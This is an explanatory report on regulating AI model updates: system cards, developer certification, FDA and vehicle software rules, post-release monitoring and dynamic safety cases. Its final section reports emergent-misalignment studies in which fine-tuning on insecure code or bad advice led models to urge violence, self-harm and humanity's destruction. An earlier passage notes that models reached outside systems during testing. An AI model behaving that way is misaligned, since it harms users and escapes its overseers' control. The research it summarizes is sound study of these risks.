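OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card. The model was better at coding and following instructions than GPT-4o, which many of those developers were using. A spokesperson told the technology news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get a separate card. The next day, OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", so whether the promise covered a model depended on whether that model counted as "frontier".

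Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that system cards are the industry's main way of telling the public what safety testing a company has done. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that GPT-4.1's better performance made a report more important. OpenAI gave a fuller answer in May, when it added the model to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with the model and was no more intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had released in April with a system card.

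OpenAI's answer is a good one for catastrophic risks, because a weaker model is unlikely to give an attacker anything new if a stronger one is already available under the same suitable safeguards. But a system card also describes how a model behaves, and a company that switches its product from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 needs to know whether the model's behavior has changed. Outside researchers soon found changes that a trigger based only on capability would miss. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o after both were fine-tuned on insecure code. SplxAI, a security company, found in about 1,000 simulated conversations that GPT-4.1 strayed from its topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o.

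SB 53 would make the dispute easier to settle, at least for new models. A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model under the law even if its maker already sells a better one, so OpenAI could no longer avoid a report on such a model by citing o3. If the company presented the model as an update to an existing one, however, the dispute would be over whether the modification was substantial.

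Google faced a similar dispute over what counts as a release. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available in March 2025 but called it experimental and published the safety documentation about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international pledge on AI safety. An "experimental" model can have hundreds of thousands of users, so the label is a weak reason to delay an assessment.

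In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a new version of its coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as High capability in cybersecurity but had not applied the safeguards against misalignment that the group believed OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods.

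The framework's wording partly supports each side. It mentions long-range autonomy when describing the cybersecurity risk, but then lists the safeguards for large-scale internal use without repeating that condition. Elsewhere, it requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model at the High level in any category. Such ambiguity mattered less when the policy was voluntary, but under SB 53 it can determine whether a company has broken the law.

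### Proposals for a federal rule

Anthropic has proposed two different triggers to the federal government. Its 2025 proposal, as Anthropic describes it, would have required developers to publish system cards at release and update them if models were "substantially modified", which has the same gap as SB 53. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed something more specific, though still a company's recommendation and not a bill. A developer would have to publish a system card for a generally available model in either of two cases:

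- The model is materially more capable, in a category such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, than any covered model the developer has released before.
- The model has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater capability.

The second condition is an improvement because it covers a model that becomes more dangerous without becoming more capable. It is also stricter than Anthropic's own policy, under which the company can usually wait until its next risk report to address a weaker safeguard. But the proposal applies when a developer deploys a model, so it isn't clear whether a developer that removed a filter from an already deployed model would have to publish anything. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic describes a broader duty that applies to every release of a covered model and every major new capability.

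*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) puts risk assessments for commercially released models first among five principles for federal legislation. Amodei runs Anthropic, so the company would be writing part of the rule that determines when its own updates need review. Under the June version of that rule, GPT-4.1 would have needed a system card only if it was materially more capable than its predecessors in one of the dangerous categories or had materially weaker safeguards. Developers switching from GPT-4o would still have had to find out for themselves how GPT-4.1's ordinary behavior differed.

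## Certify the developer rather than each version

A company that updates its model every week may replace a version before an outside reviewer has finished testing it. The company's process for testing and releasing updates changes more slowly, since much the same people run the tests each week and follow the same rules about when to stop a release. Supporters of certifying the developer want regulators to inspect that process, then let the company issue updates without separate approval for each one.

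An inspector who studies a developer's process can notice faults that a reviewer of one version would miss. Suppose a company released 50 updates last year, and managers waived a failed test on eight of them. Someone reviewing a single update would probably see no waiver, or one with a plausible excuse, but an inspector reading the year's records would see a habit. Ending that habit would improve every later version, while a fix to one model may be lost in the next retraining.

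Predetermined change control plans also rely on the company's quality system, but certifying the developer requires more trust, because the regulator hasn't agreed to the particular changes or the pass marks.

### The FDA's precertification pilot

In July 2017, the FDA began a pilot for software that is itself a medical device. It chose nine companies, including Apple and Fitbit, from more than 100 applicants, according to Applied Clinical Trials. The regulatory affairs society RAPS quoted FDA official O'Leary as saying the aim was to "replace an episodic oversight model with one that's more continuous".

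FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes the four parts of the plan. The FDA would appraise the company, decide whether a product still needed review before sale, shorten the review if it did, and track how the product performed in use.

The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), lists twelve areas for the appraisal, including leadership, risk management, outsourced work, change control and testing. The FDA also collected 250 possible measures of a company's performance and sorted them into nine categories, such as complaints, defects, regression testing and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version after a bad update). It learned more from these measures than from written procedures alone, which makes sense because a company can write an excellent procedure and ignore it. But the measures can also mislead,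 since a company with few rollbacks may be releasing good updates or failing to notice bad ones.

FDA staff then tried using the appraisals in place of some of the usual paperwork. Working from old applications, they found that a reviewer could use either a short statement that the company was precertified or a detailed report of the appraisal, but a medium-length summary raised more questions than it answered. The early appraisals also had no fixed criteria, because the agency didn't want to settle the design too soon, and their results were too vague to support regulatory decisions.

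The FDA's most important finding was that an appraisal of the developer could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. The agency also wasn't ready to say which low-risk devices could rely on an appraisal alone. A company's testing habits carry over from one product to the next, but proof that its software can detect an irregular heartbeat is not evidence that its next product can recognize skin cancer.

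The pilot also started from the premise that rigorous processes produce safe software. It had too few devices to provide much evidence on whether companies with good appraisals make safer products.

Legal limits partly explain the shortage of devices. Federal agencies need approval from the Office of Management and Budget before asking ten or more companies or people the same questions, so the FDA included only nine companies. It couldn't make them provide information that existing law didn't require, and it had trouble comparing what they volunteered.

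The FDA was also limited to using the new approach for "De Novo" applications, which are for new types of device. When it authorizes a device this way, it sets conditions that also apply to later devices of the same type, including those from companies it has never appraised. The FDA therefore could not try the approach on many products or confine the effects to the companies in the pilot.

In September 2022, the FDA ended the pilot and said that it would need new legislation to go further. Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program* had already reported, before the planned launch, that at least one industry group thought the agency needed approval from Congress. Silverman, who once led the FDA's work on device compliance, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* for reviving the idea with more support from Congress. Three months after the pilot ended, Congress gave the agency the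 power to authorize change control plans, but this power applies to devices, not companies.

### Software updates for cars

Vehicle regulators use a version of this idea. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), a carmaker needs a certified software update management system, meaning the procedures and records it uses to prepare and deliver updates. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, the carmaker can't obtain type approval, the official approval of a vehicle design, without this certificate. Assessors check the organization and the vehicle separately. The certificate is therefore required in addition to product approval, whereas the FDA hoped its appraisal of developers could replace part of the product review.

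The rule responds to a change in how carmakers sell features. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explained that manufacturers want to use over-the-air updates to add functions such as driver assistance to cars already on the road.

An identification number called the RXSWIN (Regulation X Software Identification Number) links the software to the approval. The X stands for the number of the regulation that covers the system. The safety testing company UL gives the example of steering software, which falls under UN Regulation No. 79. An inspector can read the RXSWIN from the car and use it to check the steering's approval status. The carmaker changes the RXSWIN only when a software change leads to a new or extended approval. Two cars with the same RXSWIN can therefore run slightly different software, so the carmaker also has to record which versions belong to each one.

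Suppose a carmaker wants to update the lane-keeping assistance on cars it has already sold. The new software includes a retrained camera model that recognizes worn lane markings better. Engineers first identify which cars have compatible hardware and which software versions they run. They also look for other systems that depend on the camera, such as automatic braking. UL says a management system must cover these dependencies and include a way to restore the earlier software if an update fails.

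The engineers then decide whether the update affects the approval. Suppose the approval allows lane-keeping to steer through bends with a sideways acceleration of up to 2 meters per second squared. Sideways acceleration is the square of the speed divided by the radius of the bend. At 30 meters per second (108 km/h), the tightest bend the system may steer through has a radius of 450 meters, because 30² / 450 = 2. If the carmaker wanted the system to handle a 360-meter bend at that speed, it would have to raise the limit to 2.5 and go back to the approval authority.

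| Change in the update | Effect on the steering approval | What the carmaker does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New icons on the navigation map | None | Records its reasons and releases the update |
| Retrained camera model, same steering limits | None, if tests confirm that the system still meets the approved requirements | Records the tests, keeps the RXSWIN and releases the update |
| Sideways acceleration of up to 2.5 | Goes beyond the approved limit | Obtains an extended approval and changes the RXSWIN before release |
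| Automatic lane changes | Adds a function that the authority hasn't approved | Obtains approval for the function and changes the RXSWIN before release |

The retrained camera model could meet every steering requirement and still mistake a line of tar for a lane marking when the sun is low, because approval tests cover a limited set of conditions. An update can therefore make the car more dangerous without affecting its approval. The carmaker's own tests should catch such a fault, so drivers depend on the quality of the process that the authority certified.

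Countries don't fully trust each other to judge the quality of a company's procedures. Under an interpretation summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a carmaker that plans to update registered cars needs an RXSWIN (a software identification number) for each type approval it assesses during the update process. Any authority can check those records. But when experts asked whether countries should automatically accept each other's certificates for management systems, several delegations objected, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Unlike a brake test, which should give much the same result anywhere, an opinion about a company's procedures depends more on who inspected them.

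### Regulating frontier developers as companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI regulation should apply to large developers, not to particular models or uses. Its sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI.

Much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument concerns updates. If a law requires a report on every new model, somebody has to define "new model". Developers fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software, so counting every small change would be unworkable, but technical criteria may soon miss the changes that matter. In September 2024, for example, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly trained with too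 little computation to fall under the California bill that the governor vetoed that month.

They suggest that a developer regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in models it is training, storing or deploying, and how it looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a product feature.

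This would remove one kind of dispute. OpenAI couldn't have ended the argument over GPT-4.1 by saying that it wasn't a frontier model. But it could still have said that the gain in capability wasn't substantial, which outsiders would have found hard to check. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that capabilities would still be hard to detect and measure.

They compare AI developers to banks. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, but a drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. A model that runs on its developer's computers is more like the bank's product, because the developer can change the model or its safeguards at any time. Some risks, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee, involve no change to a model.

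One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already treat linked companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such tricks would be obvious. If dangerous capabilities spread, a company spending far less than $1 billion could release a harmful model, and they admit they have no very good answer to this. Researchers at Georgetown University's CSET see an advantage in the rival approach of setting thresholds by training computation, which is relatively easy to measure and, for a given type of model, closely related to capability. California's SB 53 sets thresholds for both the model and the developer.

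The proposal deals more with whom the rules should cover than with what they should require. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it compatible with anything from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive. They don't propose a certificate that would excuse a developer from product tests.

### Auditors under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed a two-page accord on safety controls. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

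- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

Recent incidents support this attention to the company as well as its releases. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that models reached outside systems during testing.

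According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". An auditor could therefore approve a company's monitoring without judging whether the next update is safe. None of the four layers requires a new audit after an update.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to a schedule. By December 31, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

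Auditors may start a month before the standards exist. The FDA's early appraisals also lacked criteria. Because the standards are internal, two companies could pass audits of quite different strictness.

The accord is voluntary, and each company hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to offend a valuable client. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them.

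A self-regulatory organization could set and enforce common standards. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering such a body for AI. Its rules would bind every frontier developer by law, and a developer could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The Cato Institute discusses FINRA, which oversees American securities brokers, as a precedent. Critics fear that the industry would control such an organization or that its rules would stifle development.

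### When a sound process releases an unsafe product

The main objection to certifying developers is that a good process can still produce a bad version. Suppose a certified company releases an update every week, and each has a 99% chance of being safe. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe update in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. An unsafe update to a medical model could harm patients even if the company deserved its certificate.

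In aviation, the FAA authorized Boeing to let its own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The aircraft's flight-control software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Delegating certification wasn't the only cause, but Boeing's standing as a trusted manufacturer didn't prevent a fatal design error.

Regulators can respond by keeping product checks for the gravest risks. The FDA suggested appraising companies at every level of risk and using the results to shorten individual reviews. Those reviews would concentrate on clinical performance, cybersecurity and other matters specific to the device. The maker of the hospital risk score, for example, might no longer have to explain its software methods with each application, but it would still have to show that a retrained version predicted deaths accurately. A frontier developer could likewise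 issue routine updates under its certificate, but it would need an independent test before releasing a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

This is a better proposal than certification alone, but someone still has to decide which updates carry a grave risk. The developer usually decides first, as the carmaker does with its camera model. A regulator could check those decisions by fully testing a random sample of the updates the developer classified as routine. If it tested five of a company's 52 updates each year, it would have only about a 10% chance of examining any particular bad one. But the company wouldn't know in advance which five the regulator would choose, so it would have a reason to classify all of them honestly.

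## Accept less proof before release and check the model continuously in use

Supporters of the fifth view want regulators to rely on evidence from a model's use after release. If a regulator tests five of a company's 52 updates, for example, what happens to people who use the other 47 is also evidence. A company would show before release that its model is reasonably safe, then keep measuring it wherever it is used. The regulator would accept weaker evidence at the start because stronger evidence would follow.

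Use after release produces far more evidence than a study before it, which supports this view. Suppose a model makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 cases. A study of 300 cases before release has a 74% chance of finding no such error (0.999³⁰⁰). If 40 hospitals then use the model on 50 cases a day each, it will make about 60 serious errors a month, and good monitoring could find some of them.

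Studies done before release also cover only a few places. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, found that only a third of the studies had tested their models on independent data. In direct comparisons, the ranking score often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 on the independent data. A model that drops from 0.85 to 0.75 has lost more than a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

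### Recurring local validation

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that a model's success at other hospitals doesn't guarantee that it will work at the next one or show that it is useful there. They recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly while the model is in use. They took the idea from software companies that routinely monitor and update the models they run.

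A hospital that followed this advice for a surgical risk score would first run the score on its own past records. It might then run the score on current patients without showing staff the results. If the score's ranking and calibration were good enough, the hospital would switch on the alerts and repeat the test every few months and after any update or major change in care.

Some of the necessary tools now exist. In 2024, Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released seismometer, free software that hospitals can use to evaluate models on their own data. In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance that includes continuing checks on AI tools.

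Small hospitals will struggle to get clear answers from local tests. A hospital that performs 200 operations a month, with a death rate of 2%, expects four deaths. Even if nothing has changed, it will see eight or more in about one month in 20, so one bad month is weak evidence about the model. The hospital would have to collect data for longer or pool it with other hospitals. Outside studies therefore remain useful, especially for showing how much a model's results vary between sites, which no single hospital can measure. Local tests work better alongside these studies than as the replacement Youssef and colleagues propose.

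### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a similar idea for medical devices that use generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. Most of the more than 1,000 AI devices the agency had authorized didn't use generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. Generative devices accept open-ended questions and give varying answers, so they are hard to test thoroughly before sale.

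The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* poses 26 questions, and the agency accepted comments until October 19. The document isn't draft or final guidance and doesn't propose a change in policy. The agency left open whether it would need new legal powers.

The FDA suggests judging risk on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, which increases from giving information to directing the user, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the medical software consultancy Innolitics, gives some of the agency's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even though the software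 only produces text. Among software that acts alone, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

Under this approach, adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an answer less directive. The FDA would also look at whole conversations, because a chat can begin with general information and end with instructions. Sending every patient to the emergency department would also count as a fault.

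Riskier software would need more evidence, but the FDA hasn't specified how much. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that it is also unclear how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device.

Testing before release would resemble a doctor's training and licensing. Examiners can't test a doctor on every possible patient, so they test knowledge and judgment on a selection of cases. The FDA calls the software equivalent benchmarking, which means running many standard tests on the finished product as customers will use it. The ten proposed test areas include recognizing emergencies, staying within the approved task, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses and giving consistent answers when a question is reworded. Software that acts through other programs would also have to detect when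 one of them failed.

Good test scores may not carry over to real patients, so the FDA adds a second step, clinical confirmation. It lists five methods, in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients, and a device wouldn't always need the last one. Each method has weaknesses:

| Method | What evaluators do | What they may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the device on stored data from real patients | How people respond to its answers |
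| Shadow deployment | Run it during daily work but keep its outputs out of patient care | Whether staff would trust it too much |
| Standardized patient interactions | Have trained actors consult it | Problems with patients unlike the actors |
| Clinician adjudication | Have clinicians judge its handling of real cases | Errors that clinicians also make |
| Prospective study | Follow patients as they use the device, sometimes in a randomized trial | Rare errors and later changes |

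Many medical questions have no single right answer, so the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician. It asks how large such studies should be. Lenz, of the law firm behind FDA Law Blog, argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that acceptance criteria should come from a specification of what the device must do, and that the FDA doesn't discuss how a company should write one for a product whose outputs vary and may change continuously.

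### What the FDA would get in return

The FDA's most important question for re-certification is whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring after release. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the kinds of monitoring under consideration.

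In periodic re-benchmarking, the company repeats the tests from before release and compares the results with the original pass marks. This can reveal changes in the device's behavior. But as with a change control plan, the test can go out of date. If doctors lower the recommended dose of a drug, a chatbot that still recommends the old dose will keep passing until someone corrects the answer key.

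Independent clinicians could catch that mistake by reviewing a sample of real questions and answers. They could also notice patients or uses that the original tests didn't include. But their time is expensive, so they would see only a small share of the cases.

Drift detection is cheaper because software can check every case for changes in the inputs or in the device's performance. If a chatbot starts sending twice as many people to the emergency department, software can flag the increase, but a person still has to find out whether the chatbot has become too cautious or a flu epidemic has begun. The FDA asks whether AI supervisors could do some of the monitoring.

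The original tests would also serve as the baseline for updates. A company would run the same tests on the changed device. Depending on the change, the FDA might then have the company keep the results in its own records, follow a predetermined change control plan or wait for authorization. The agency asks separately about changes by the supplier of the underlying model.

None of this is close to becoming a general rule. The guidance on change control plans came years after the FDA first proposed them. But Covington notes that the agency authorized the first plans as early as 2020, before Congress had provided for them. The agency could likewise begin device by device, accepting less proof before release in exchange for continuous monitoring in use.

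Lenz is skeptical because the FDA has made a similar offer before. Its guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allowed data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her firm's experience, the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. She also thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers.

### Who wants the trade

More than 500 comments had arrived by the time RAPS published *GenAI*, an article on the competing advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, healthcare providers and device companies among the commenters.

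In November 2024, Innolitics proposed to an FDA advisory committee that regulators accept less proof before release in exchange for continuous monitoring. It also promised to comment on the 2026 paper. It argues that a study before release covers only one version and one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company that has no sales yet. It says monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted and costs money only while the product is earning it. Innolitics sells regulatory and engineering services to these companies, so it would benefit if more of them reached the market.

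Its argument is convincing about errors but weaker about benefits. Monitoring can show that a device gives bad advice but usually can't show that patients are better off with it than without it. A randomized trial can, because it has a comparison group.

Innolitics' own design for monitoring also relies heavily on AI. One model would write test cases suited to each hospital, software would determine the right answers, and the company would compare them with the device's answers every night. This could quickly detect a change in the device. But if the models made the same error about a disease, the device would still pass. The FDA proposes that any AI grader be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model, which would reduce this risk but not remove it.

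Business groups are more concerned with how the FDA would classify devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to guide how much evidence a device needs. But the Chamber fears that a small difference in classification could lead to a large difference in regulation, so companies would design products to fall just below a boundary. It wants worked examples, including cases where shadow deployment provides enough evidence. It also objects to the idea of general "competency" and prefers tests of specific tasks, which would make results easier to compare after an update.

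Hospitals and doctors mainly object to doing the monitoring themselves. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. The American Hospital Association filed its recommendations on the last day for comments (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). In a December 2025 letter, the association suggested that coordinated measurement after release might help streamline clearance, and complained that companies may have to file several applications for one technology as its uses expand.

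Device makers had already resisted new monitoring duties when the FDA asked in 2025 how to evaluate AI devices in use. Industry groups urged the agency to rely on existing controls, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that locked models might not need monitoring after release, though models that keep learning might need special checks, MedTech Dive reports. AdvaMed, another trade group, had similarly argued that the current framework was probably sufficient for generative AI and that new rules could hinder progress, RAPS reports.

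These positions make the trade harder to carry out, though they don't reject it outright. If hospitals and device makers both got what they wanted, makers would be responsible for monitoring, but no new rule would require them to do it. The FDA would accept weaker evidence before release and get little in return. The Consumer Technology Association, which opposes burdensome mandates, acknowledged in its letter to the FDA that few established protocols exist for deciding who should monitor these tools and how. A regulator could reduce the problem by making continued sale depend on the monitoring results and setting a date when authorization would lapse if the company hadn't delivered them.

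### Safety cases that respond to new measurements

Frontier developers can also use monitoring to keep a safety argument current. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Carlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes linking the claims in a safety case to indicators, which are measurements with limits set in advance. If an indicator crosses its limit, software marks the linked claim as doubtful and alerts the developer to the parts of the argument that depend on that claim. The approach comes from self-driving cars, and the paper demonstrates it on a template for safety arguments about cyberattacks.

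Suppose a developer claims that its coding model doesn't enable a novice to break into a small company's network. That claim depends on three others:

| Supporting claim | Indicator | At release | Claim reopens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model can rarely carry out an attack by itself | Simulated attacks it completes, retested monthly with the best public tools | 4% | Above 10% |
| Real attacks are at least as hard as the simulated ones | Confirmed break-ins by novices who used the model | None | At the first case |
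| Filters block most requests for help | Testers' attack requests that get through | 2 of 200 | Above 2% |

Three months later, someone publishes a free program that lets the model plan and run long series of commands. The developer hasn't changed the model, but it completes 14% of the attacks in the next monthly test. The software reopens the first supporting claim and the main claim above it. The argument that thieves can't steal the model's weights stays closed, because it doesn't depend on that test.

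The filters still block 99% of requests, but the safety argument depends on them much more than it did at release, when they were a backup for a model that could rarely carry out an attack. The 99% figure comes from 2 failures in 200 requests, a result that could also occur if the true failure rate were 3%. The developer would need a larger test before relying on the filters. In the meantime, it could block the new program or restrict who may use the model for security work.

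If instead a novice broke into a real network while the model's test score was still 4%, the developer would have to re-examine the claim that the simulated attacks are a good guide to real ones. The break-in would suggest that they aren't, so another low score on the same simulations wouldn't help.

This method can detect a change in risk even without an update, which a rule based on new releases would miss. But Carlan and colleagues emphasize that the first version of the argument must still be correct, especially for the most severe risks. An indicator that counts break-ins reveals a problem only after someone has been harmed. That may be tolerable for small thefts, but developers shouldn't wait for a confirmed biological attack to learn that their argument was wrong.

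### While the evidence accumulates

The 60 serious errors a month in the hospital example would provide useful data, but each one would affect a patient. A company can reduce the harm by limiting how many people depend on a new version early in its use.

The model could start in shadow deployment, with its answers hidden from the clinicians treating the patients. If other clinicians reviewed 3,000 of its cases, they would have a 95% chance of catching at least one instance of an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases, provided they recognized it when they saw it. A 300-case study would have only a 26% chance. The model would not harm patients during this stage because its answers would not affect their treatment.

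In a staged release, the company would then use the model for a small share of real cases. At 5% of the 2,000 daily cases, the model would make about three serious errors in a month instead of 60. The company could increase the share as results came in, or return all cases to the earlier version if the results were bad. It should decide in advance which results would trigger a rollback, because managers who have just announced a new product will be tempted to wait for more data.

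A staged release can also provide the comparison group that ordinary monitoring lacks. If the company chose at random which hospitals received the model first, researchers could compare patients there with patients at hospitals still waiting for it. This would give the release some of the strengths of a trial, though patients should know they are part of an evaluation.

Shadow deployment works less well for a chatbot. A patient's second question depends on the chatbot's answer to the first, and in shadow mode the patient never sees that answer. The company can replay old conversations or hire actors, but it won't learn how real patients react until some of them start using the product.

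Rollback has limits too. It works only if the company keeps the old version in working order and can switch back quickly. A frontier developer that has published its model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded. A medical company can withdraw its model, but it can't undo a treatment a patient has already received.

Accepting less proof before release in exchange for continuous checks therefore makes most sense when errors are mild, reversible and quick to appear. The FDA's grid covers how severe an error might be, but not how soon anyone would notice it. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone with chest pain to stay home, the mistake may become obvious within days, but if it wrongly dismisses a slow-growing skin cancer, the mistake may go unnoticed for years. By then, the company may have replaced the model several times.

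## Can the effects of an update be predicted from its size or place?

Full tests are expensive, so companies and regulators would like to tell from an update itself how much testing it needs. Engineers doing a change impact analysis look at where the change was made, assuming they can trace its effects outward from there. Compute thresholds are based on the size of the update, on the assumption that a small amount of extra training has small effects. Both assumptions have failed in experiments on language models. Narrow training can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects, and improvements that take little compute can add as much ability as a much larger training run.

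### Insecure code and harmful answers

Nobody can trace the effects of retraining through a network's weights, but a company might hope to predict them from the subject of the training data. If it fine-tuned a model on programming examples, it would retest only the model's programming.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a narrow update can have broad effects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call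 this emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on secure code, and that version didn't show the effect. The effect therefore came from the flawed answers rather than from training on code in general.

How often the model misbehaved depended on the questions. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the rate was 20% on eight questions that the researchers picked afterward because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. The 6% is the fairer estimate. Neither figure predicts the rate in ordinary use, because the researchers wanted questions that might draw out bad behavior.

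Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery and counterfeiting. Training on matching sets of correct advice did not have this effect. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, which is a problem for a company that relies on people to spot bad examples in its training data, because subtle errors are harder to spot.

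### The same training, different models

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the code experiment on 12 open models, training each on secure and on insecure code, with two random seeds. They counted only the harm beyond what the secure-code version showed. Three models became misaligned in one of the two runs. Two others, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both, and each has more than 200 billion weights.

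In one of their tests, the model had to finish a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

Small models aren't necessarily safe. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B, which has only 7 billion weights, gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before it was trained on wrong advice. Afterward, over 40% of its answers were misaligned.

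In the widest comparison so far, Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on each of 13 data sets, using the same procedure for all 104 combinations. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and discrimination, and calculated the shift in each as the increase divided by the largest increase possible. If a model deceived people in 20% of its answers before training and 60% after, the shift would be (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to the model's size. However, their largest model had 70 billion weights, so they didn't test the larger sizes at which Schreiber and Goldstein found the most consistent effects from code.

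Some of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, since its scores on ordinary tests also fell by almost seven points. Qwen3.8-27B may have avoided the shift because its unusual design left much of the network untouched by the training method. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they don't know how much the results vary between runs.

These differences matter to any company that reapplies its own fine-tuning whenever a supplier releases a new base model. Even if the training data and procedure are identical, good results on the old base model are weak evidence of how the new one will perform after fine-tuning.

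### Predicting where the harm will appear

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to a "toxic persona". They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, associated with toxic characters, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made that model misaligned too, and weakening it in the misaligned models made harmful answers rarer. In some cases, the researchers could use the feature to detect misalignment before their ordinary tests found anything wrong.

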